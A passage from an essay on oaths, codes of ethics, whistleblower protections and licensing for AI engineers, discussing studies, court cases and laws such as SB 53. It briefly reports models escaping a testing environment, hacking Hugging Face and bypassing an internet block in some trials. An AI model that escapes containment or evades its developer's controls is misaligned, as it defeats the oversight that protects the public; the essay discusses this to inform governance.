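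Wolpert also argued that researchers can't foresee how others will use their discoveries. The biologists who cloned frogs in the 1960s only wanted to know whether cells lose genes as an embryo develops. He thought scientists should make their knowledge and its possible uses public, and leave the ethical decisions to elected governments. This approach suits frog cloning better than AI, because a laboratory that published a dangerous model might cause harm before voters could consider it.

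Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* now requires candidates not only to sign but also to study for eight to ten hours and write an essay of 1,000 to 2,000 words or complete a similar project. Organisers judge the commitment the work shows and return it for revision if it is unsatisfactory. This is a small test of motive, but candidates may rewrite the pledge and decide for themselves what is ethical, so two candidates could make opposite promises. Thousands of students signed the original version in the 1990s and 2000s. British Pugwash's page showed 53 sign-ups in July 2026.

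According to a historical note from UC Davis, the chancellor at Berkeley formally reprimanded the physicist Charles Schwartz for requiring a class to take a 1970 oath that science should enhance life and not harm people. A required oath is poor evidence of motive, because students who don't mean it will swear it to stay in the class.

In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), the lung specialist Nikolaos Siafakas wrote an oath specifically for AI. Students of computer science, programmers, roboticists and logicians would take it, preferably at graduation. They would promise to make AI beneficial and safe, to use it to improve space travel, never to use it to develop lethal weapons, and to oppose misconduct "even if my life is in danger". Siafakas suggests that people who break the oath could lose the right to work in AI, which assumes that the law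 requires permission to do so. He accepts that an oath isn't enough, and wants institutions that can distinguish malpractice from an accident.

In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the surgeon Dana Suskind proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It has nine promises, and the most demanding is "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." An engineer who took this literally couldn't build superintelligence until somebody knew how to control it, or help publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Suskind says the oath is meant to guide engineers, not to slow them down, so she may not have meant the promise so strictly. She doesn't say who would administer the oath or what would happen to an engineer who broke it.

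### The Oxford Oath

The Oxford Oath, from the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), is the proposal closest to a motive condition. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, a group of Christian academics started the work after engineers in the industry showed interest, and theologians, engineers and others met to draft the oath. OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025) dates that meeting to 22 and 23 September 2025. A researcher can swear the oath before witnesses either in the presence of God or "in the light of truth and my conscience".

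OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* contains ten promises, including to work with humility, make the work governable, advance the common good and, lastly, uphold the oath itself. Another is "I will align my work with worthy motivations and objects of attention." Each researcher applies this motive condition to herself, because the text doesn't define a worthy motivation or appoint anyone else to judge it. Martin could have kept this promise, as he understood it, on the day he shortened the test. The promise of humility would have troubled him more if he took it seriously.

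It seems that nobody had formally taken the oath by June 2026. The theologian Lyndon Drake (2026) explained in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* that the organisers wanted some months to reflect before forming a fellowship of oath-takers, because an oath should last a long time. Meanwhile, people could sign a companion letter, OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which had 97 confirmed signatories in May. Signatories commit themselves to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when it conflicts with their work, and acknowledge that some people have much less power than others to speak out. This wording is realistic, but a frightened engineer could also use it to decide that staying silent is wise.

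A stricter oath can have worse problems. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) would have signers support only colleagues who follow the oath and insist on "detaching" the others from scientific ranks. Some of its examples are straightforward, such as people who repeatedly fabricate data. Others involve disputes about sex and gender, and a magazine editor who ridiculed voters after an American election. Many scientists would see some of these as political disagreements. AI laboratory staff who had to enforce such an oath on each other could remove a colleague for her opinions while believing they were defending ethics.

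### Codes that associations enforce

Most software engineers who have made a professional promise made it to an association. The two best known, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), both have a code of ethics for their members. The ACM's 2018 code requires members to avoid harm and to report signs of risk in a system. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to "blow the whistle", though the code warns against careless reporting. IEEE members promise to put public safety first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public.

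The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, is more specific. Its preamble says that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". The full version tells engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. That rule would give a clear answer to the engineer who found 4 failures in 200 trials.

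Both associations can expel a member for a serious breach. But an expelled engineer can keep working, because no frontier laboratory requires its staff to belong to either.

The Dutch bankers' oath carries a stronger penalty. Since 2015, everyone who works for a bank in the Netherlands has had to swear or promise to act with integrity, weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and put the customer first. Anyone can report a banker to an independent foundation, and a disciplinary committee can reprimand or fine bankers or ban them from banking for up to three years.

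| Promise | Who makes it | To whom | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student Pugwash pledge | Students and, in America, anyone who wishes | Pugwash organisers | None stated |
| Siafakas's oath | Students and AI scientists | A university or licensing body | Possible loss of the right to work in AI |
| Hinton Oath | AI engineers | Not stated | None stated |
| Oxford Oath | People who work on AI | Witnesses, and God if they choose | None stated |
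| Gams's oath | Researchers and developers | Not stated | Exclusion by colleagues |
| ACM and IEEE codes | Members | The association | Up to expulsion |
| Dutch bankers' oath | All bank employees | Their employer | Reprimand, fine or temporary ban |

AI companies have also supported such principles. On 4 December 2026, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch of ten principles that followed a meeting with King Charles III. One is that humans must always control AI, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles don't prescribe a regulatory system, so they add no penalties to those in the table.

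### Does reading a code change decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Participants then chose what they would do in 11 dilemmas, mostly based on cases programmers had described online. The code made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among students or professionals.

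One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%). The number willing to cheat is more striking than the difference between the groups, which has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Even if the code had reduced cheating by 13 points, the experiment might well have missed it. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a code adds to that message.

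Knowing about the scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The experiment didn't randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. The result is still a reason to teach engineers about real disasters, which is cheap and probably useful even if it improves only their knowledge of the risks.

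In several earlier experiments in other fields, people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, but other experiments found no effect. Gogoll and colleagues, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argue that codes can barely guide software developers' ethical decisions. This claim seems too strong for a code with a definite rule about failed tests, but it is fair for a code that tells an engineer to contribute to human well-being, which both Helen and Martin think they are doing.

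### Oaths and small lies

The evidence for oaths is better, at least for simple lies. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) asked 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Some took one of 21 honesty oaths beforehand, and a comparison group took none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect.

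*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2024) reports that the 44 experts who helped to propose and select the oaths predicted the results better than laypeople did, but that neither group picked the most effective oaths. A committee drafting an oath for AI researchers therefore shouldn't rely on its own sense of which words will work, and could test several versions first. None of the proposed AI oaths appears to have been tested this way. The experimenters concluded that oaths could be "low-key, cost-effective interventions", in a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society.

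This research needs large trials. In 2012 a well-known paper reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments didn't confirm this, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found strong evidence that part of the data was fabricated.

Players in the tax game know the true answer and choose whether to lie within minutes of swearing not to. An engineer who chooses a gentle check because she suspects a model would fail a harsh one can do so without lying. She may also have taken her oath six years earlier, and her colleagues may all be making the same choice. The trial is good evidence that the right oath can reduce small, immediate lies, but almost no evidence of how an oath affects technical judgements over a career.

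A laboratory could apply the finding more directly by asking engineers for a promise when they could lie. On each test report, the engineer could sign a statement that she ran the agreed checks, listed every failure and knew of no harsher check that the model would probably fail. The last part would make it a lie to keep quiet about such a check, and lying is the kind of dishonesty that oaths seem able to reduce. The signed statement also gives managers specific claims to compare with the records, so it would have some effect on selfish engineers too.

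It is hard to tell how the Dutch bankers' oath affects behaviour over a career, because nearly every banker had to swear it at about the same time, leaving no comparable group who didn't. In the same year the Netherlands limited most bankers' bonuses to 20% of their fixed pay, which could also have changed behaviour. Researchers can remind some bankers of the oath before an experiment and not others, but this measures the effect of the reminder rather than of swearing the oath. The oath didn't prevent every serious failure. In 2021 ABN AMRO paid €480 million to settle a case about weak controls on money laundering between 2014 and 2020, and its staff had been under oath for most of that period. Such failures can happen even when employees keep the oath, for example if a bank employs too few people to check its customers.

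### Why medicine may be a poor model

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known argument against copying medical ethics. He identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

A principle such as "do no harm" has practical force in medicine largely because of the conditions doctors work under. Doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies with many aims, and the people they might harm are often neither clients nor users. Doctors can also learn what a good doctor does from their profession's long history, and they have tested methods for turning a principle into a decision, including past cases and hospital committees. Patients can sue for negligence, and medical boards can punish doctors.

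Some of these differences matter less for AGI. People who disagree about fairness can agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, so AGI researchers have at least one common aim. The lack of tested methods is more serious. A surgeon who promises to do no harm can learn which operations usually work, but there is no established way to show that an AI much more capable than people is safe. Until there is, a disciplinary board could punish an engineer for hiding a result but would often have no standard for judging whether she had been careful enough.

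Scientists interviewed for *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) disagreed about the comparison with medicine. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist, pointed out that AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects, and saw an oath as a useful first step. The computer scientist Daniel Roy called the analogy "too impoverished". Medicine's own record is mixed. Siafakas and D'Agostino both mention the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Siafakas says that most Western medical schools still use the Hippocratic Oath, but D'Agostino reports that most no longer require graduates to recite it.

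One reply to Mittelstadt is that people built medicine's institutions and could build similar ones for AI. In the mid-nineteenth century, almost anyone could practise medicine in the United States, and rival schools of doctors disagreed about the causes of disease. States restored licensing towards the end of the century, and the worst medical schools closed in the early twentieth. Sharma, the legal scholar who would make AI engineering a licensed profession, hopes for a similar change. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk AI, so he seems to have thought AI could develop the institutions an oath needs. But medicine took decades to change, and OpenAI and Anthropic may build AGI sooner than that.

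Sharma describes individual engineers as the people with "the actual power to shape AI", while Drake thinks that most people who work in AI have limited power but still have to make moral decisions every day. Both can be right, since an engineer may be the only person who sees a fault and still be unable to stop the launch. Many nineteenth-century doctors had their own practices and could decline to give a treatment. An engineer with one employer and a mortgage can also refuse, but she may lose her job for it.

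### Refusing on principle

Courts have considered whether a professional oath lets an employee refuse an order. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho in New Jersey, objected to developing a diarrhoea medicine for infants because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project. She regarded this as a demotion, resigned and sued, saying the work would have broken her Hippocratic Oath.

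In 1980 New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but only if the code expressed a clear public policy. The court held that a general promise to do no harm was too vague to stop this research. The company still needed government permission before testing the medicine on people, so no patient was in immediate danger. The judges also feared chaos if each doctor could decide by her own conscience whether a project should continue.

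An AI engineer who had taken the Oxford Oath or the Pugwash pledge would probably do no better than Pierce in such a court. The court might also see her training run as an early stage of research, even though a model, unlike a medicine, can escape before release. A promise never to approve a model that has failed a required check would help her more than a promise to serve the common good, because a judge could tell whether her employer had asked her to break it.

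Some laws protect conscience directly. Britain's Abortion Act lets medical staff with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in abortions, except in emergencies. A similar rule for AI could let engineers refuse to work on weapons or superintelligence without having to prove that the project was dangerous. Because the laboratory could ask someone else, this would be safer than giving every engineer a veto, but it would also seldom stop a project. If five engineers could do the job and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 3%.

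### A duty to speak and a reason to stay silent

A duty to report danger is of little use if reporting it ruins people's careers. In 1972 the rail operator in the San Francisco Bay Area dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. That October, a few weeks after the system opened, a train ran off the end of the track and injured several people. The engineers sued, and the IEEE submitted a brief arguing that an engineer's duty to public safety was part of the employment contract. The engineers settled before the court ruled.

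Reporting a risk can be very expensive for an employee of an AI company. Suppose an engineer would give up $50,000 to protect outsiders from a certain risk, and would lose $2 million in shares if her employer dismissed her. If reporting brings a 10% chance of dismissal, it costs her $200,000 on average, so she doesn't report. If a law let her recover nine tenths of any loss, the average cost would fall to $20,000 and she would report, even though her values hadn't changed. Without that protection, only people who cared at least four times as much as she does would report to the laboratory.

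Abbas, Senges and Howard (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists*, suggested discussing their oath with technology firms and personnel departments so that employees who took it would have support. But an employer that supports an oath may later want to launch a model that an employee believes would violate it. McNamara and colleagues mention that software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but didn't tell the authorities.

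OpenAI's exit agreements once required departing employees never to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this in May 2024, the company said it wouldn't take anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them were anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to do four things:

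- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the most controversial. If 1,000 employees know a dangerous secret and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. This is the unilateralist's curse again. The signatories reduced the risk by making publication a last resort, but a regulator who can read the secret and act on it would reduce the risk further.

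### What the laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was partly a response to such complaints. From August 2026, European Union rules protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

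| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of the act | Contractors, and most engineers who only make models more capable |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law | Dangers that are legal |
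| EU rules | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that are legal, and in practice many staff outside Europe |
| Proposed federal act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, security flaws that could allow theft, and failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers | Staff who go only to the press |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. A model that bypassed an internet block in 4 of 200 trials might qualify, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. Even if her concern was justified, she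 might not know whether the law covered her.

The act does protect her if she reports a breach of the developer's published safety framework, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It may also help her to refuse, because California's general law forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an illegal act. If her manager tells her to skip a check that the framework requires, she has a good argument that this would be illegal, but a vague framework wouldn't give her that argument. A precise framework therefore gives engineers stronger rights against their company, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep it vague.

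SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's managers and to colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The act does not protect employees who go to a journalist. The European rules go further and can cover public disclosure when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But an engineer fired in California for sending a report to Brussels would have difficulty using European law to get her job back.

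Protection also makes motives less important. Helen has no reason to report a colleague's shortcut if she might lose her bonus, but she might report it if doing so were safe and rewarded. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no such payment. Rewards could attract false or exaggerated reports, but they would also bring in information from people whom an oath would not influence.

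### Refusing together

A laboratory can easily replace one engineer who refuses a task, but not hundreds. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025.

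It is uncertain whether American law protects employees who sign joint letters. SB 53 wouldn't protect an engineer merely for signing a public letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", which AI employees published in July 2026, because such a letter is addressed to the public rather than to an official or a responsible manager. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and a court might decide that the speed of AI development isn't a working condition. In practice, a thousand signatories have some protection because few companies would dismiss a thousand engineers, but the first ten people to sign take most of the risk.

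Employees can use the same power against people who are trying to restrain their company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Some signatories probably believed the board had endangered the company's mission. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt.

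## Licences for individual researchers

The OpenAI employees who brought Altman back had power because the company couldn't replace 700 people at once. A licence could give some of that power to a single engineer. If only licensed engineers may approve a model, and the rules forbid them to approve one that has failed a required check, an employer gains little by dismissing an engineer who refuses and asking another. An oath doesn't give her this protection, because the next engineer may never have sworn it.

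Helen could hold a licence of this kind, but some licensing boards also ask whether an applicant has good character. American lawyers have faced that question for generations, and their experience is the best guide to how a similar test would affect AI.

### From the classroom to the tribunal

Sharma describes how AI engineering could become a licensed profession in roughly five steps:

1. *Training.* Universities would teach a common curriculum. Very few AI degrees now require courses in safety, security or ethics, and these would.
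2. *A licence.* Congress would create a federal board to examine applicants, as it has for pilots and the operators of nuclear reactors. The board would decide which tasks need a licence, and might create several grades.
3. *Standards.* Engineers would write detailed technical and ethical rules for each use of AI. Sharma's model is the manual that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing.
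4. *Malpractice.* People harmed by careless work could sue the engineer, even if they had no contract with her.
5. *Discipline.* Colleagues or the public could complain to a tribunal, which could fine an engineer, send her for training, restrict her work or take away her licence.

One of Sharma's examples shows how this could change a night like the one with the 4 failures in 200 trials. In 1981, walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A senior engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He argued that each engineer answered only for his own part, but his professional society held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design answers for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. A head of safety who told the engineer to ship while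 half asleep would then risk his own licence, which might make him more careful.

Her malpractice rule could work less well. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though carrying them wasn't yet a general custom. In a malpractice case, the jury has to accept the profession's customs and decide only whether the defendant followed them. Sharma likes this rule because it protects careful engineers from jurors who don't understand the work, and leaves room for respectable minority opinions. But if every frontier laboratory cut its containment test to three days, three days would become the custom, and Martin would have a good defence.

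Sharma agrees with critics of licensing that some professions use it to keep competitors out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She describes how doctors persuaded legislatures to write weak standards into law and how medical boards often fail to enforce the standards they have. To avoid these problems in AI engineering, she proposes keeping the standards out of statutes, funding the licensing board properly, letting a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the board's rules, and giving people who don't practise AI engineering as many seats on it as those who do.

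Sharma also relies on antitrust law, which fits her plan badly. The 2015 Supreme Court decision she cites concerned a state board controlled by dentists, and it exposed such boards to antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises them. Sharma wants a federal board, and antitrust law generally doesn't apply to the federal government. The board's non-practising members would therefore have to be the main restraint on its practising members, many of whom would probably come from a handful of frontier laboratories.

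Sharma expects a personal licence to increase competition, because an engineer could take it with her to a new company, whereas a company's licence keeps talent at the big firms. This makes sense for a start-up that sells medical software. A portable licence would matter less at the frontier, because an engineer who leaves to build AGI also needs billions of dollars' worth of computers.

### Models that nobody sells

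Sharma separates the practice of AI engineering from the science. She argues that an engineer who explores new methods in a research laboratory wouldn't need a licence, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. This would exempt some of the most dangerous work on AGI. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face got out of a testing environment, not a product. Sharma also lets the board decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. If the board decided that it didn't, the engineer who found the 4 failures could do her job without a licence.

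Rules like those medicine already has for drug trials could close the gap. An American doctor who leads a trial of an unapproved drug normally signs a federal form promising to supervise it personally, follow the agreed plan and report harmful effects. The Food and Drug Administration can inspect her records, and can bar her from testing new drugs if she repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules. Nuclear law goes further and requires a federal licence to operate a reactor's controls, even at a university, where the reactor sells no electricity.

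A law that copied these rules would change Sharma's plan in several ways. Whether an engineer needed a licence would depend on what she does, such as directing a training run above a certain size or giving an untested model access to the internet, and not on whether her employer sells the result. Somebody would have to sign for each large run before it began. Malpractice suits would contribute little, because there is usually no victim who could sue until a model escapes or reaches the public, so the board would need inspectors who could enter a laboratory and read its records. A high threshold would exempt students working with small models, but it would need regular revision, because a capability that takes an enormous training run today may take a modest one in two years.

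### Whether there is anything to enforce

Choi (2024) observes in *AI Malpractice* that scholars who think AI developers owe the public special duties hardly agree on what those duties are. Sharma reads him as doubting that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no settled standards. She replies that these are reasons to create a profession, since doing so would force the experts to agree on something. An incomplete standard can still forbid the worst practices, and established professions also face uncertainty. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and accountants had to improvise when cryptocurrency appeared.

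That is a reasonable reply to the doubt, but Choi's argument is different. He thinks courts should defer to an occupation's customs when its work depends on judgement because the science is uncertain, when even careful practitioners often get bad results, and when society can't do without the service. Disagreement among experts therefore counts in favour of a professional standard. Where experts agree, a jury can apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

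AI developers are a borderline case under this test. They choose some settings by trial and error, but Choi considers much of the rest of their work routine and expects it to become more uniform. Bad results are common. His main doubt is whether society needs AI as it needs medicine, and in 2024 he thought it didn't yet. Until it does, he would prefer strict liability, under which whoever creates the risk pays for the harm, however careful they were. American law treated aviation this way when few people flew, and relaxed the rule once flying became ordinary.

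AI is more common now than when Choi wrote. But his reasoning would seem to keep research on unreleased models under strict liability even if chatbots became as necessary as doctors, because nobody outside a laboratory depends on those models yet. Strict liability would be a good rule for moderate accidents, because a laboratory couldn't avoid paying damages by showing that its competitors were just as careless. It wouldn't help with a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

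Choi and Sharma also disagree about whether licensing has to come before malpractice liability. Sharma cites American courts that refused to treat computer specialists as professionals because they had no licence or binding code of ethics. Choi answers that courts began applying malpractice law to doctors and lawyers when the education and ethics of both professions were still unsettled. The court decisions support Sharma's description of current law, but if Choi is right about the history, judges could hold AI engineers to a professional standard without waiting for Congress.

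Neither has a ready-made set of rules to draw on. According to Lawfare, long efforts to define reasonable practice in ordinary software development have failed, factions are sharply divided, and there is little evidence that any approach is obviously safer than another. Sharma hopes that a profession would produce agreement, but this depends on AI engineers agreeing where software developers have not.

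### Forty-four software engineers in Texas

Texas had long reserved the title of engineer for licensed people, and in June 1998 its engineering board agreed to license software engineers too. A member of the board's advisory committee reported in Communications of the ACM that 44 people held a software engineering licence in May 2002. There was no examination in software engineering, but people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the engineering examinations if enough licensed engineers vouched for them. The committee member knew of no evidence that licensing had made companies leave the state, as opponents had predicted it would.

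Two professors at Rice University, sceptical from the start, reviewed the scheme's first four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. They found "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about licences, and their former students told them that Texas software companies hardly noticed it. As a precaution, the professors had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

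They had expected little benefit because companies write most software and can judge the programmers they hire. A civil engineer, by contrast, often sells services directly to the public or a government, which may not be able to tell a good engineer from a charlatan. This argument is stronger for skill than for safety. OpenAI can tell whether an engineer is good at training models, but most of the people she might harm are outsiders who had no part in hiring her.

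The ACM, the computing association whose code of ethics McNamara and colleagues tested, voted against licensing software engineers in May 1999. A year later, it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had begun to promote licensing. ACM (2002) explained that applicants would have had to pass examinations on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The association also thought the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody knew enough to make such a promise.

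Better examinations would solve the first problem but not the second, which is more serious for AGI. A board can check whether an engineer understands test results. But there is no established way to build a safe superintelligence, so a board that appears to certify that she can build one misleads everyone who relies on the certificate.

A national examination in software engineering began in 2013. NCEES, which ran it, announced in 2018 that it would drop the examination after April 2019 because only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the examination had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES's director of examinations said that where state boards don't regulate a profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam."

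Texas is therefore good evidence that software engineers won't seek a licence they don't need, but weak evidence about a compulsory one. Even if a licence were compulsory, small numbers would be a problem for AGI. Choi cites a 2019 estimate that the world had as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists. A licence only for people who direct the largest training runs might have a few hundred candidates, many of whom would know their examiners personally. Examiners might be reluctant to fail a former colleague, or might want to fail one who had joined a competitor.

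### A century of testing lawyers' character

American lawyers have to prove good character as well as knowledge. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2015) reports that a governor of Maryland required this in 1707 and that nearly every state did by 1928. Applicants have to disclose any criminal record, their employment and financial history, and often their mental health. Examiners assume this information helps predict who will cheat a client.

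Deborah Rhode, a legal scholar at Stanford, published the best-known critique of the character test for lawyers, *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, in 1985. She argued that the test protected the profession's reputation and monopoly as well as the public. States had made it stricter when the sons of immigrants began to apply. She also found that examiners disagreed about what counted as bad character. One Michigan committee refused to certify an applicant because of an offence involving a fishing licence ten years earlier, while other examiners in the state admitted people convicted of child molesting and of conspiring to bomb a public building.

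Very few applicants fail. Levin cites Rhode's figure of 0.2% in the 1980s, and more recent estimates of 0.14% in Connecticut and between 0.18% and 1% in some other states. At Rhode's rate, a board that tested 5,000 AI researchers would exclude ten of them, which might be acceptable if those ten were the people who should be excluded.

LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline* describes an attempt to find out how well the test predicts misconduct. Researchers took the files of lawyers admitted in Connecticut between 1989 and 1992 and compared those who were later disciplined with those who weren't. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) examined 1,343 applicants. Some of the information in the files was associated with a higher risk of discipline, but its predictive power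 was "extremely low". Several warning signs were also more closely linked to minor discipline than to serious discipline, which is the opposite of what a test of character should find.

The researchers suggest that the course of a lawyer's career may explain some of these links. A graduate with large debts, for example, might have to practise alone and take whatever clients she can get. If unhappy clients complain and she is disciplined, her debts will have predicted it even though her character was as good as anyone's. Levin (2014) describes the same research in *Rethinking the Character and Fitness Inquiry* and considers the extra risk so slight that examiners would be very unlikely to refuse anyone because of it.

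The study could follow only people who became lawyers. Connecticut refused one or two applicants a year, so including them would hardly have changed the results, but the test may have discouraged some dishonest people from going to law school. Discipline is also an imperfect measure, because clients don't notice or report everything. An older study in Minnesota did find a relationship between applicants' pasts and later discipline, though Levin says its design wasn't rigorous. The Connecticut result is the best available and a fairly strong reason not to copy the test for AI.

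Medical schools' records of unprofessional behaviour did somewhat better. One likely reason is that teachers had watched their students at work, whereas the examiners of lawyers look mostly at arrests, debts and illnesses. A licensing board for AI would learn more from whether an applicant had ever falsified a test report than from her bank statements. Asking about falsified reports would also do less damage than asking about mental health, because mental health questions discourage some law students from getting treatment. Even then, the board would be examining conduct. Discovering whether an applicant wants to help people would be harder still, and the lawyers' test doesn't try to do it.

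### Questions an American board couldn't safely ask

Examiners also used the test to keep communists out of the legal profession, and the applicants' lawsuits set limits that would apply to licences for AI researchers. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that New Mexico couldn't exclude Rudolph Schware for having once belonged to the Communist Party, because a requirement must have a rational connection with fitness to do the work. The same day it ruled in favour of Raphael Konigsberg, whom California had rejected, and warned that examiners could make "good moral character" mean almost anything. California then rejected him again for refusing to answer questions about the party, and in 1961 the Court allowed this by five votes to four.

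In 1971 the Court held, again by five to four, that Arizona couldn't reject Sara Baird for refusing to say whether she had ever belonged to an organisation that advocated overthrowing the government by force. On the same day it let New York ask applicants whether they had joined such an organisation knowing its aim and intending to further it. The line between these cases isn't very clear. Roughly, a state may ask about intentions connected with unlawful acts but may not punish people for their beliefs.

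A federal AI board could therefore ask whether an applicant had hidden a failed check. It would take a legal risk if it asked whether she supports a ban on superintelligence, or whether people born in a thousand years matter as much as we do. Even a milder question, such as "Do you care about the people your work may affect?", could be challenged. If Helen honestly answered that she works for the money, and the board rejected her, she could argue that it had punished her for her thoughts. The board would have to connect her answer with the safety of her work. Her lawyer would point to her perfect record and perhaps to the Connecticut study.

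The US Constitution restricts governments but not private employers, which is a good reason to leave any test of motives to laboratories. A laboratory can ask about a candidate's motives, although federal law forbids religious discrimination and California protects employees' political activity.

American law also protects some research as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because the government wanted him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, which export rules classed with weapons. A federal court in California agreed that his code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the question still open, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights.

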